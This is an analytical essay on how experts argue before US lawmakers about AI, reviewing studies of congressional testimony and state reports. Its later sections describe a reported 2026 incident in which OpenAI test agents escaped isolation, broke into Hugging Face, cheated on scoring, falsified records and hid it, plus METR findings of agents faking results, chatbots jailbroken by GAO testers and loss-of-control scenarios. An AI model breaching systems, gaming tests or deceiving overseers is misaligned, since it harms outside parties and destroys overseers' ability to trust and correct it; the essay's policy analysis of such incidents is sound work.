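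It is less certain that Blumenthal got the idea from Altman's testimony. He had already mentioned the promise of curing cancer in his opening statement in May, before any witness spoke. Altman could still have been the source, since witnesses submit written statements in advance and Blumenthal said that Altman and Montgomery had also met privately with senators. The hope may instead have been common in 2023.

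Leach's quotation from Durbin is weaker evidence. Durbin called AI's positive potential enormous and gave examples, and Leach ends the quotation at "The list goes on and on." In the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Durbin immediately added that the danger was "profound, as well". He too spoke before the witnesses did.

Warnings lose their qualifications in the same way. The witnesses in July were Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic; Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer at the University of Montreal; and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Bengio said in his opening statement that human-level AI could be "a few years or decades" away. According to the committee's transcript of that hearing, also titled *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Blumenthal later told the three that they all seemed to agree superhuman AI was not decades away and was perhaps only a couple of years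 off. Bengio answered that there was a lot of uncertainty and it could take a couple of decades.

Experts also misquote each other. In July, Bengio told senators that Altman had warned them AI could go "terribly wrong", but Altman had said "quite wrong". Senator Durbin had repeated the phrase correctly at the May hearing.

So industry influence is probably only part of the explanation. People tend to drop a claim's hedges when they retell it, as in Fahnestock's magazine examples, and they do this to alarming claims as well as hopeful ones. Bengio could correct Blumenthal because both were at the hearing, but an expert has no chance to object when a senator repeats the claim in a speech a month later.

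### How well the study holds up

Leach describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and puts the industry's share at ten of sixteen participants. The list at the end of her study has 21 people:

| Leach's category | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Technology industry only | 8 |
| Technology industry combined with academia or AI ethics research | 3 |
| Formerly in the technology industry, with or without a current academic post | 2 |
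| Academia only | 3 |
| Media companies and trade associations | 3 |
| State government | 1 |
| Academia, formerly civil society | 1 |

On the strictest count, the industry supplied eight of 21 witnesses, or 38 percent. Adding the three people with mixed affiliations makes 11, just over half. Adding the two who had left the industry makes 13, or 62 percent, about the same proportion as ten in sixteen. But OpenAI sent neither of those two, Helen Toner, a former member of its board, and William Saunders, a former member of its technical staff. The mixed group includes Marcus and Bengio, who both asked for much stricter oversight of AI companies. The word "overwhelmingly" is too strong for any of these counts.

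Leach did all the coding herself. In this kind of research, a second person often codes some of the passages independently to show how far the two agree, but Leach does not report such a check. It would have helped most with the belief that AI is inevitable. Leach acknowledges that Altman never explicitly called AI inevitable but treats the belief as implicit in his testimony, where another reader might not have found it. She also does not count how many passages express or contradict each belief.

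Leach's search also missed the belief that AI is dangerous, which meets her own description. Industry witnesses often expressed it, and senators took it up too. Amodei told the July hearing that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks. Bengio warned of losing control of superhuman AI, and Russell said that most of his work over the past decade had been on the problem of control. Blumenthal told them that their written testimony reinforced people's nightmares. None of Leach's three themes covers this. She quotes Russell's estimate of AI's cash value, for instance, but not the warning about machines taking control that came right after it.

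Some of Leach's quotations mean something different in context. She cites Blumenthal's comparison of AI to a gold rush as evidence that he thought Congress could not meaningfully shape the technology's development. He did doubt that a pause would happen, but he was complaining that the gold rush had no rules and few law enforcers, and he had opened the same hearing by calling for a regulatory agency, licensing, testing and "real laws, enforceable laws". Leach also introduces the case for a hands-off approach with Senator Amy Klobuchar's phrase about an American way of putting things in place, but Klobuchar was talking about putting guardrails in place.

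Leach argues that senators absorbed the industry's ideas, but the order of events in one of her examples doesn't support this. To illustrate inevitability, she quotes Dally on the genie and then says that Booker used the same metaphor. She labels Booker's remark as coming from the first hearing and Dally's from the third. Dally may have picked up the metaphor from Booker, but more plausibly both were using a cliché.

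Leach states her position openly. She adopts the linguist Emily Bender's description of "AI" as a marketing term, regards the industry as extractive, and ends by agreeing with Bender that the technology will never live up to the hype. Taking a position is acceptable in interpretive research, and stating it helps readers allow for it. But her position determines which beliefs she counts as misunderstandings. If AI brings enormous benefits, the senators who expected them understood it correctly. Her claim that AI will never live up to the hype is also a forecast, and she offers no more evidence for it than the witnesses did for theirs.

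Some of the premises behind Leach's position are now out of date. She writes that AI models copy and predict but do not learn, and that their output only mirrors existing knowledge. By late 2026, AI systems had proved mathematical results that people had failed to prove for decades, and computers had checked the proofs. The models could not have copied these proofs, because nobody had written them. Leach also introduces AI agents mainly as something companies advertise, and objects to the suggestion that they reason or make decisions. That description was already doubtful in March, and it has become much harder to defend since hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face.

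Altman's 2023 hope that AI would help people make new discoveries has therefore come true, although a cure for cancer is still only a hope. This progress doesn't answer Leach's complaint that witnesses in 2023 gave senators little they could test, because a forecast can come true even if the person who made it gave no reason to believe it. A better answer is that the witnesses did offer some evidence. In the statement Leach quotes, Altman also said that an app called Be My Eyes was already using GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to help visually impaired people find their way around.

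### What state committees leave out

Many US states have set up committees to study AI, and their reports show what lawmakers and officials chose to record after hearing from experts. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) found such committees in 31 states, 18 of which had published a report. They compared the risks in those reports with the AI Risk Repository, a catalog of more than 700 risks drawn from 65 documents, mostly research papers, and sorted into 24 types. Several researchers developed the coding scheme together. One then applied it to all 18 reports, recording every explicit mention of a risk, however brief, and the rest of the team reviewed the findings.

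| Type of risk | Research documents that mention it | State reports that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 13% or 16% |
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | 48% | 0% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 33% | 5% |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 61% |
| Lack of transparency or interpretability | 33% | 50% |
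| AI performing worse for some groups than for others | 17% | 50% |

The first row has two figures for the state reports because the researchers give 13 percent in their text and 16 percent in their table. Thirteen percent is impossible with 18 reports, since two would be 11 percent and three would be just under 17. The right number is probably three reports, but the gap is large either way.

None of the 18 reports mentioned misalignment, the possibility that AI might pursue goals of its own, although almost half of the research documents did. At the Senate hearing of July 2023, two of the three witnesses, the researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, made loss of control a main theme. State committees, by contrast, relied heavily on companies and officials. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside participants came from industry.

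Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is lopsided. The repository's compilers selected documents because they classify AI's risks, so those documents mention many risks. State committees usually had other aims as well, and a report on chatbots for state agencies, for example, can reasonably omit biological weapons. Eleven of the reports gave economic growth as a motive for studying AI, and ten gave improving government services.

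That explains low figures in every category better than it explains the pattern. The state reports mentioned discrimination about as often as the research did, and mentioned unequal performance and lack of transparency more often. They left out the most extreme harms. The researchers call these high-risk, low-likelihood scenarios, but a cyberattack by AI agents no longer belongs in that category.

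They also scored how thoroughly each report discussed benefits and risks in nine areas, with zero for no mention, one for a brief mention and two for a substantial discussion. Benefits scored higher overall. For government services, the 18 reports together scored 30 of a possible 36 points for benefits and 21 for risks. For agriculture, they described benefits but no risks. These results agree with Leach's claim that officials readily accept the promise of AI, and they come from different documents and a more transparent method.

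However, the reports can't show what experts told the committees. An expert may have warned a committee about misaligned AI and the drafters may have left it out, or nobody may have raised the subject. Without knowing which happened, researchers can't tell whether experts soften their message for lawmakers.

### Counting topics and words

In December 2023 the Chamber of Progress, which describes itself as a center-left technology industry coalition, announced an analysis of 28 AI hearings held that year, in which an AI model sorted what people said by topic. According to the group's *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023), Republicans were far more likely to bring up China and American competitiveness, and Democrats were more likely to bring up discrimination, misinformation and labor.

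The group also found that over the course of 2023, lawmakers moved from deepfake audio clips and talk of a new federal agency to examining specific harms in particular sectors. Ruth Whittaker, the group's policy manager and the author of the analysis, presented this as a sign that Congress had made the effort to learn about AI.

The Chamber of Progress had an interest in that conclusion because it is an industry group that welcomed the move away from a new regulator, although it says its corporate partners have no vote or veto over its positions. The week of the May hearing, it wrote to members of the subcommittee about AI's positive effects. Afterward, in *Senate hearing with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman focuses on generative chatbots*, it complained that lawmakers had an early sense of AI's risks but less vision for its benefits. Lawmakers may have learned something over the year. The later hearings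 may also have been held by committees with narrower responsibilities, which would have changed the topics even if lawmakers' views had stayed the same. The reported difference between the parties is easier to believe because it gives the group no obvious advantage.

Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, studied how AI was framed in tweets and news articles rather than in hearings. His paper *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024) draws on about 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. He made lists of keywords for three ways of framing AI: innovation, ethics and international competition. A tweet or article counted toward every frame for which it contained at least one keyword.

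In early 2017 almost none of Congress's tweets about AI used the ethics frame. By the end of 2019 about half did, more than used the innovation frame. The share using the competition frame rose from almost nothing to about a quarter. This complicates Leach's account, because it suggests that members of Congress were already talking about both AI's harms and the contest with China years before Altman or Dally testified. But politicians write tweets to be noticed, and 1,477 in three years is not many for the whole of Congress.

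Schiff then tested whether Congress followed the public. In weeks when public tweeting about AI was one standard deviation higher (a measure of how much a number varies), members of Congress posted about 1.5 more AI tweets than their average of 6.7, a rise of 22 percent. Tweets about innovation rose 20 percent, or less than half a tweet a week. He found no reliable effect for ethics and competition. Congress had hardly any effect on the public. Schiff warns against reading these results as cause and effect, since a news event could prompt both groups to tweet. People who use the hashtag #AI are also an unrepresentative sample of the public. He suggests that legislators may rely on experts for military and geopolitical questions, but he did not test this.

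### Lawmakers and peers

None of this research measures whether the same expert argues differently before lawmakers than before other experts. Leach read only testimony. Migineishvili and colleagues compared documents by different authors, and the Chamber of Progress and Schiff studied what people talked about, not how they supported their claims. A keyword search would not distinguish "AI may one day help cure cancer" from "AI is curing cancer."

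To find out, a researcher would have to match testimony with the same person's professional work. The testimony is not hard to get. *C-QUERI* (2025), a dataset of questions and answers in Congress, contains transcripts of 16,130 hearings with 69,149 witnesses over about 20 years. It includes only transcripts available by April 2022, so the researcher would have to add the AI hearings that followed the release of ChatGPT. Congress takes between two months and two years to publish a transcript, so the official record of Kokotajlo's hearing may not appear until 2028.

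Testimony is hard to match with professional work. Bengio and Russell have published a great deal for other scientists, but chief executives such as Altman mostly speak to customers, investors and the press. An expert might also talk more about policy in the Senate because senators ask about it. Comparing prepared statements with papers would avoid that problem, because experts write their statements before senators question them, but it would miss any shifts that happen under questioning. To study those, a researcher would have to find a similar challenge in both settings, such as a senator and a reviewer who each doubted the same forecast.

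Such a study would also have to treat each kind of claim separately. Kokotajlo kept his forecast the same for the Senate but softened his recommendations, and a single score for caution would have hidden that difference.

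## Arguments from incidents and tests

Some witnesses use a past event to support a warning about AI systems that don't exist yet. At the Senate hearing of September 30, 2026, that event was the breach of Hugging Face. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) told the subcommittee that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems". Opponents can check the observations in such an argument, but not the warning drawn from them.

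### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a set of hacking exercises for AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but many found a way to communicate, and hundreds broke into the systems of Hugging Face, whose platform developers use to store and share code. Painter told the senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, as Liu reported. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and about 700 of those joined the breach. Painter said that the agents had also looked for ways to cheat on the exercises and spent days trying to hide it.

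Most of these figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. The three differ from Painter only on the total number of agents, which they put at "tens of thousands." Painter's total implies that 7 percent of the agents attacked Hugging Face, and theirs implies at most half that share. Neither percentage measures how readily an agent would join an attack, because most of the agents never used the message board, and more than half of those that did took part.

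Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI later reported that credentials on four other platforms had been compromised too. OpenAI took at least a week after the first misbehavior to discover that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

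The agents' motive is harder to establish, because investigators have to infer it, whereas they can count messages. The Decoder's early account gave the goal as stealing the solutions to the exercises. Within weeks, Wijk and colleagues had studied the agents' messages and written reasoning and concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked.

### What Painter, Hobbhahn, Gaudette and Ohm claimed

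Senator Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chairs the subcommittee, said Sam Altman had declined an invitation to testify. The five witnesses included a former OpenAI researcher, Kokotajlo, but nobody to give the company's side.

Painter's testimony was the most closely tied to the incident. He told senators that agents can now finish tasks that would take human experts days, and that they do too much, too quickly, for people to supervise in detail. Companies therefore rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). Painter asked the government and the companies to publish more about what the models can do, how well safeguards work, and when agents misbehave.

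Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research said that researchers already see "scheming", in which a model knowingly deceives people while pursuing other goals, and that AI capabilities are improving faster than the tools for monitoring them. He also forecast that the leading companies could have fully automated AI researchers within two years. He recommended stronger monitoring, as well as independent evaluations throughout a model's development, and wanted developers to make sure that people can still read a model's reasoning.

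Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hobbhahn how far away AI systems were from communicating in a form people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn answered, explaining that in the previous year researchers had studied an OpenAI model whose reasoning was partly not in English and not fully understandable. His example was only one model, but a senator who remembered just the short answer might think that all advanced models had become unreadable. The example still matters for any future inquiry, because Wijk and colleagues reconstructed much of the July breach by reading what the agents had written.

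Kurt Gaudette of Dragos described how attackers use AI against industrial equipment. He said AI is "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry", though not necessarily creating new kinds of attack. His example was a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, where an AI system helped an attacker try thousands of passwords quickly. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default credentials. The case is good evidence that attackers use AI and that an ordinary precaution can stop them. It isn't evidence that AI agents disobey the people running them, because this one was apparently doing what the attacker wanted. Gaudette said many small and midsize American utilities lack the staff and money to watch their networks, and he asked for better information sharing and a clear federal contact during attacks.

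Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm addressed who should pay for the damage. He thought existing laws on negligence, defective products and deceptive practices might cover some cases, but that criminal laws fit badly because they usually require proof of intent. He urged lawmakers to consider strict liability when AI agents cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a company pays even if nobody proves it was careless. His proposal might not cover the Hugging Face breach, because nobody was hurt and a platform for sharing code may not count as critical infrastructure. Hawley wanted a broader rule, under which "if you break it, you pay for it."

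A liability rule depends less on forecasts than most proposals about AI do. If agents never cause damage again, companies will owe no damages, although they may still spend money on insurance and precautions. The rule is therefore a natural proposal for someone who is convinced by the incident but doubts predictions.

### From one breach to a general warning

Painter and Hobbhahn's testimony, taken together, supports an argument with four premises, though neither of them set it out in this form:

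1. AI agents broke into Hugging Face although OpenAI did not intend them to.
2. The breach shows a tendency of AI agents to break rules in order to succeed at a task.
3. The tendency will persist in stronger systems.
4. Present safeguards will not be enough to prevent those systems from doing serious harm.

The conclusion is that Congress should act before such systems arrive.

Nobody seriously disputes the first premise. OpenAI disclosed the breach itself and has called it a warning.

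Good evidence from outside the incident supports the second premise. In May 2026, two months before the breach, METR published a report on the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It listed 44 incidents in which AI agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In some, the agents faked results or covered their tracks. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the main conclusion was that agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. But to calculate how often agents misbehave, METR would also have to know how many tasks they completed without misbehaving.

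The conditions of the test also matter. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had usually been given an impossible exercise by mistake. OpenAI described one of the models involved, an internal one, as "highly-persistent". The evidence may therefore show only that persistent agents break rules when they cannot succeed honestly. That isn't very reassuring, because people often give each other impossible tasks at work and will presumably give them to AI agents too.

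Some incidents support the premise better than others. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and found three cases since April in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside companies. *AI models are escaping their cages*, from Rep. Lieu's office, distinguishes these cases from OpenAI's, in which agents exploited an unknown vulnerability to reach the internet. Claude had internet access because a vendor had granted it by mistake, so only what the models did afterward could be evidence of a tendency. A witness who adds up "escapes" at different companies will overstate how often agents break through a barrier.

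The witnesses start to extrapolate with the third premise. The agents that attacked Hugging Face included some of OpenAI's most advanced models, so the problem has not gone away as AI has improved. Whether it will continue depends on what caused it. If one training run happened to reward cheating, OpenAI might be able to correct it. If agents learn to break rules whenever developers train them hard enough to succeed at difficult tasks, stronger agents will probably do it too, and may be better at hiding it. METR has said a proper investigation should try to trace misbehavior to particular training runs. The investigation of the July breach did not cover earlier incidents during training, so it can't show which explanation is right.

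The evidence on the fourth premise is mixed. In July, OpenAI's safeguards clearly failed to keep the agents isolated or alert the company quickly. The company has since promised stronger isolation, tighter restrictions on internet access and more monitoring, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. Researchers told reporters that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). They may well be right, but Wijk and colleagues did not assess OpenAI's planned remedies.

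"Serious harm" also covers a wide range. A repeat of the July breach at a hospital would be serious and would require no great advance in AI, whereas a general loss of control over AI would require much more. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* points out that METR does not claim current agents could take over, since the agents lack the judgment and reliability to withstand a serious investigation. When Hobbhahn called the recent incidents "warning shots" and added that "we may not be so lucky" next time, he was therefore making an argument about possible consequences. The incidents make that argument more credible, but they don't show how likely serious harm is.

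Painter's request for more disclosure depends on only the first two premises. Even someone who expects the next generation of models to behave perfectly would have reason to want to be told if they don't. Kokotajlo's proposal to cut the computing power used for AI research depends much more on the last two.

### Six days at OpenAI

Critics of the investigation have focused on who controlled it. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote to Altman that giving "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access is not public release", according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). He also noted that the investigators could not rule out errors in their analysis, much of which they did with AI.

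OpenAI originally planned to host the investigators for two days at the end of July. It then invited them back twice in August, first to clear up questions about the data and then to give them a more complete set of transcripts. The investigators had thought a word that kept appearing in the agents' messages referred to a phase of a project, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name. Without the extra visits, they would probably have published the mistake.

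Wijk and colleagues disclosed the other limits. OpenAI set the period they could examine, June 26 to July 13, and excluded a later compromise of its own infrastructure and its response to the incident. It could remove any non-public information from their report except the general scope and terms of the work. It also let them print only thirty raw excerpts from the agents' reasoning, though their private report to the company had contained more than 100. They stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. This assurance is useful, but it can't cover records they never saw.

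The records they did see were hard to analyze because there were about 1,300 transcripts, each extremely long. They used AI agents, which they described as "often-unreliable", to do much of the reading. In roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had successfully falsified some of the record, though always on a small scale.

METR took no payment for the work but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The investigators also acknowledged that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and that they worried a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They wrote that this worry affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, although they stood by their conclusions.

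These limits probably made the incident look milder than it was. OpenAI had little reason to hide evidence that would have made it look better, and METR said it worried about being too harsh. After the investigation, Reuters reported previously undisclosed, unauthorized communications by agents on more than ten websites, according to TechSpot. So Casar's objection only slightly weakens the claim that a serious breach occurred, but it weakens claims about the cause more, because the missing training records could make the tendency look either more general or easier to fix.

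It is also unclear how typical the breach was. Senator Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said at the hearing that policymakers don't know how many such incidents occur, because companies may never report many of them.

### Compelling companies to show their records

Before the hearing, House members had requested OpenAI's internal logs of the breach by August 24 and received some of them on August 31. On September 9 Hawley sent Altman 16 questions, including a request for every incident since the company's founding in which its agents had compromised test environments or outside systems. The answers were due on October 1, the day after his hearing. Senator Chris Van Hollen separately demanded that federal cybersecurity agencies get access to information about the risks of OpenAI's models.

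OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). This doesn't answer the objection that outsiders can't check the company's account. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and their job did not include confirming its claims.

A lawsuit over the breach may force OpenAI to disclose more. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued the company in a California court the day before the hearing. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". If the case goes ahead, the group can demand relevant documents and question employees under oath, and a judge can enforce those demands.

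Others want investigations that don't depend on a lawsuit. In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, a Brennan Center for Justice brief, Toh (2026) argues that the government must evaluate systemic failures with the aim of meaningful regulation. That inquiry would cover more than the events of one week in July.

METR's proposal is more technical. Companies would log incidents systematically, and independent researchers would lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones. The researchers would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. Ideally, they could also retrain models without parts of that data to see whether the behavior disappeared. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Such an investigation would be the best available test of the third premise,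 because researchers would look for the cause of the behavior instead of assuming one.

METR addressed this proposal to the companies, which could refuse. A reader commenting on an online copy of the investigators' report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, wanted outsiders to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates plane crashes. If companies did not agree, the reader thought Congress should consider requiring both after sufficiently severe incidents. The comparison is a good one because the board can issue subpoenas, so its investigators don't have to worry about being invited back. The law also bars people from using the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages over the accident, which gives airlines one less reason to resist an investigation.

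In July, six House members from both parties introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to have them audited for security by independent auditors accredited by the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). An audit could find weak defenses before an incident, but it would be less likely to explain why agents had tried to get past them.

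The companies prefer voluntary arrangements. Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers signed an accord at the White House committing them to use external auditors, and Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first "embedded evaluator", with access comparable to an employee's. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Accenture would see far more than METR did in six days, but it would have more to lose by criticizing Anthropic. At the September hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed a White House safety pledge described as "morally binding", saying that companies could stop being morally bound. The senators ended the hearing without agreeing on what to do next.

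### The Government Accountability Office's covert tests

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to see whether they would help someone plan a terrorist attack. Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, had requested the test. All four chatbots refused at first, but within 12 hours each had produced information that could help, including possible targets and methods, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026). The GAO concluded that misuse of the technology was a growing risk to national and economic security.

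Because the tests were covert, the companies could not choose the testers, limit the questions or edit the results, which removes Casar's objection. But a tester posing as an ordinary customer sees only the public product, not the internal models or training records that an invited investigator might examine.

The GAO's finding shows that safeguards against misuse can fail when a person keeps trying. It does not show whether AI agents will break rules on their own, which was the danger at Hugging Face. How much the chatbots add to the danger of misuse depends on what the same person could have found with a search engine and whether the plans would have worked.

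OpenAI called the findings concerning but said that the GAO had tested an older version of ChatGPT months earlier, and that the company's safeguards had improved considerably since then, including in its GPT-6 models. This is a fair objection to using the tests as a measure of today's ChatGPT, but it doesn't show that the GAO was wrong about the version it tested, and it applies to only one of the four chatbots. An official report on AI will nearly always describe a model that its developer has since replaced, so if this reply were enough, companies could dismiss almost any government test.

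Hassan drew a much stronger conclusion than the GAO. She said that if Congress did nothing, it was a question of "when – not if" someone would use AI to carry out a major attack. Twelve hours of testing four chatbots can't establish that forecast. She promised that one of the Homeland Security Committee's first hearings in the new Congress would examine AI's risks to security and critical infrastructure. By then the GAO could repeat the test on OpenAI's newer models, again without telling the company, to find out whether the safeguards have improved as much as OpenAI says.

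## Arguments from the size of the harm

Applied to losing control of AI, the consequence argument has four premises:

1. Losing control of AI could kill most or all people, and nobody could undo it.
2. The probability of that outcome is not negligible.
3. The proposed measure would lower the probability.
4. The measure would cost less than the expected harm it avoids, which is the size of the harm multiplied by the reduction in its probability.

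Witnesses who argue from the size of the harm say lawmakers should adopt the measure because human extinction would be terrible and nobody could undo it. Few people dispute that it would be terrible. Its permanence matters because regulators usually learn from accidents. After a plane crash, investigators look for the fault and airlines fix it, but nobody could learn from human extinction.

### What a reduction in risk is worth

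US agencies value safety rules at about $13 million for each life saved, a figure based on what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. The United States has about 340 million people, so at that rate the death of every American would be a loss of about $4,400 trillion. Cutting the probability of this outcome by one percentage point would be worth $44 trillion, more than the country produces in a year, and cutting it by one in a million would be worth $4.4 billion.

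The number of lives and the value of each are the same in both cases. Only the reduction in probability differs, which experts dispute. A measure also can't remove more risk than exists. The table below assumes a measure that removes a tenth of whatever risk exists.

| Probability of catastrophe without the measure | Reduction | Value of the measure |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 percentage points | $88 trillion |
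| 10% | 1 percentage point | $44 trillion |
| 1% | 0.1 percentage points | $4.4 trillion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | $44 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million | $440 million |

If such a measure cost $1 billion, it would be worthwhile in every row except the last. If it cost $10 trillion, as a long halt to AI development might, it would be worthwhile at 10 or 20 percent but not at 1 percent. Someone who proposes an expensive measure therefore has to be more precise about the probability than someone who proposes a cheap one.

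The $13 million figure comes from small risks and becomes unrealistic for large ones. It implies that each American would pay $13 to cut the risk by one in a million, which is plausible, but $130,000 to cut it by one percentage point, which most people don't have. The $44 trillion therefore indicates only that such a reduction would be worth a great deal, since Congress could not spend that much. The calculation also leaves out the nearly eight billion people in other countries and everyone who might be born later.

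### Bengio and Russell in July 2023

In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) made this argument to senators without giving a probability. He acknowledged a lot of uncertainty about the most extreme risks, but wrote that "the amplitude of potential negative impacts is such that I lean towards prudence".

To show that a catastrophe was possible, he asked the senators to imagine a superhuman AI with internet access and a bank account. He concluded that it was hard to guarantee that such an AI couldn't copy itself onto other computers, make money by fraud, or pay people to work for it. That is a good reason to take the scenario seriously, but most things that people can't rule out never happen. One item on his list, breaking into other computers, has since been observed, when OpenAI's agents did it to Hugging Face.

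Bengio named four factors in major harm from AI: who has access to powerful systems, whether the systems' goals match people's, how capable they are, and how much they can do in the world. He called these choke points because a government could make harm less likely by acting on any of them. For example, it could license the people who handle the most capable systems, or limit what those systems can do online. He did not estimate how much any of these measures would reduce the risk.

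He also quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper's remark that if experts disagreed this much about whether a plane would land safely, nobody would let it take off. The comparison is persuasive about who should bear the burden of proof. But aviation regulators use a numerical standard, under which a catastrophic failure in an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Grounding one plane also gives up little, whereas Bengio himself expected AI to bring large benefits.

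Stuart Russell told the same hearing about risks "up to and including human extinction". In his written statement (Russell, 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*), he argued that preparing too early is far better than preparing too late. His example was Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, who in 1933 dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that an eminent expert can be badly wrong about what is impossible, but not how often that happens. A critic could list breakthroughs that experts promised and never delivered.

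Russell also addressed the burden of regulation. He pointed out that a restaurant needs about ten permits, yet some 50,000 new restaurants open in the United States every year. That is decent evidence that licensing alone need not stop an industry. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-108*, he went further in his spoken statement, saying there was "no real tradeoff between safety and innovation", since an AI system that harms people is not good AI. This argument rules out a tradeoff by definition, but a safety rule can still delay systems that would have harmed nobody.

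One of his proposals looks better now than it did then. He asked for a kill switch that people would have to use if an AI system broke into other computers or copied itself. A kill switch is useless until somebody knows to press it, and three years later, as Kokotajlo told the New York City Council, OpenAI took days to find out what its agents had done to Hugging Face.

None of the three witnesses that day gave a probability of catastrophe in his opening statement. Dario Amodei spoke of a "substantial risk" that AI would help people carry out biological attacks. Elsewhere, Bengio gave a 20 percent probability of catastrophe that year, and Amodei has given 10 to 25 percent, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). One senator may take "substantial" to mean 2 percent and another 40 percent.

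### Invented numbers, delay and tiny chances

Critics say that people who put a probability on AI catastrophe are making the number up. Humanity has never lost control of AI, so there is no frequency to measure, and multiplying a guessed probability by $4.4 quadrillion gives an expected loss that is also a guess.

Supporters can reply that lawmakers who do nothing are guessing too, because they assume the risk is too small to matter. Lawmakers can also work backwards from the cost. At $13 million a life, a measure costing $100 billion pays for itself if it cuts the probability of every American dying by about 1 in 44,000. A committee then needs to decide only whether the measure would reduce the risk by more than that, which is easier than agreeing on a probability of extinction.

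This reply is useful but incomplete, because nobody can measure such a small change, and some measures might increase the risk. If a slowdown applied only to the most careful companies, for example, less careful ones could take the lead. A witness who wants senators to take a small reduction in risk on trust should at least explain why the measure wouldn't backfire.

Another objection is that the argument leaves out the cost of delay. Russell himself estimated the benefits of safe general-purpose AI at $14 quadrillion, mainly from raising everyone on Earth to a respectable standard of living. If people value a benefit 5 percent less for each year they have to wait for it, a one-year delay would cost nearly $700 trillion. The delay would be justified only if it cut the probability of every American dying by about 15 percentage points.

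That comparison is unfair because it sets benefits for the whole world against American deaths alone. If all eight billion lives are valued at $13 million each, the loss from extinction is about $104 quadrillion, and the delay has to cut the risk by only about 0.6 percentage points. Counting everyone lowers the required reduction by a factor of more than 20, without any new evidence about AI. Witnesses who say that the benefits outweigh the risks, or the reverse, should therefore state whose benefits and whose deaths they are counting.

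Supporters of a delay add that people can end it if it proves unnecessary, but can't reverse extinction. This is a strong reason to accept some delay. But a delay is only partly reversible, because ending it wouldn't bring back patients who died waiting for a drug that AI would have helped discover.

The arithmetic also seems to justify too much. If reducing the risk by one in a million is worth $4.4 billion, anyone with a frightening story could justify spending billions. If future generations count as well, even a chance of one in a trillion might be enough. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger persuades someone to hand over a wallet by promising an astronomically large reward, which is almost certainly a lie. One answer is that equally remote stories support the opposite policy. Halting AI might, for instance, leave humanity without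 the technology to stop some future plague. When there is no evidence for either story, the calculation can't show which policy is better.

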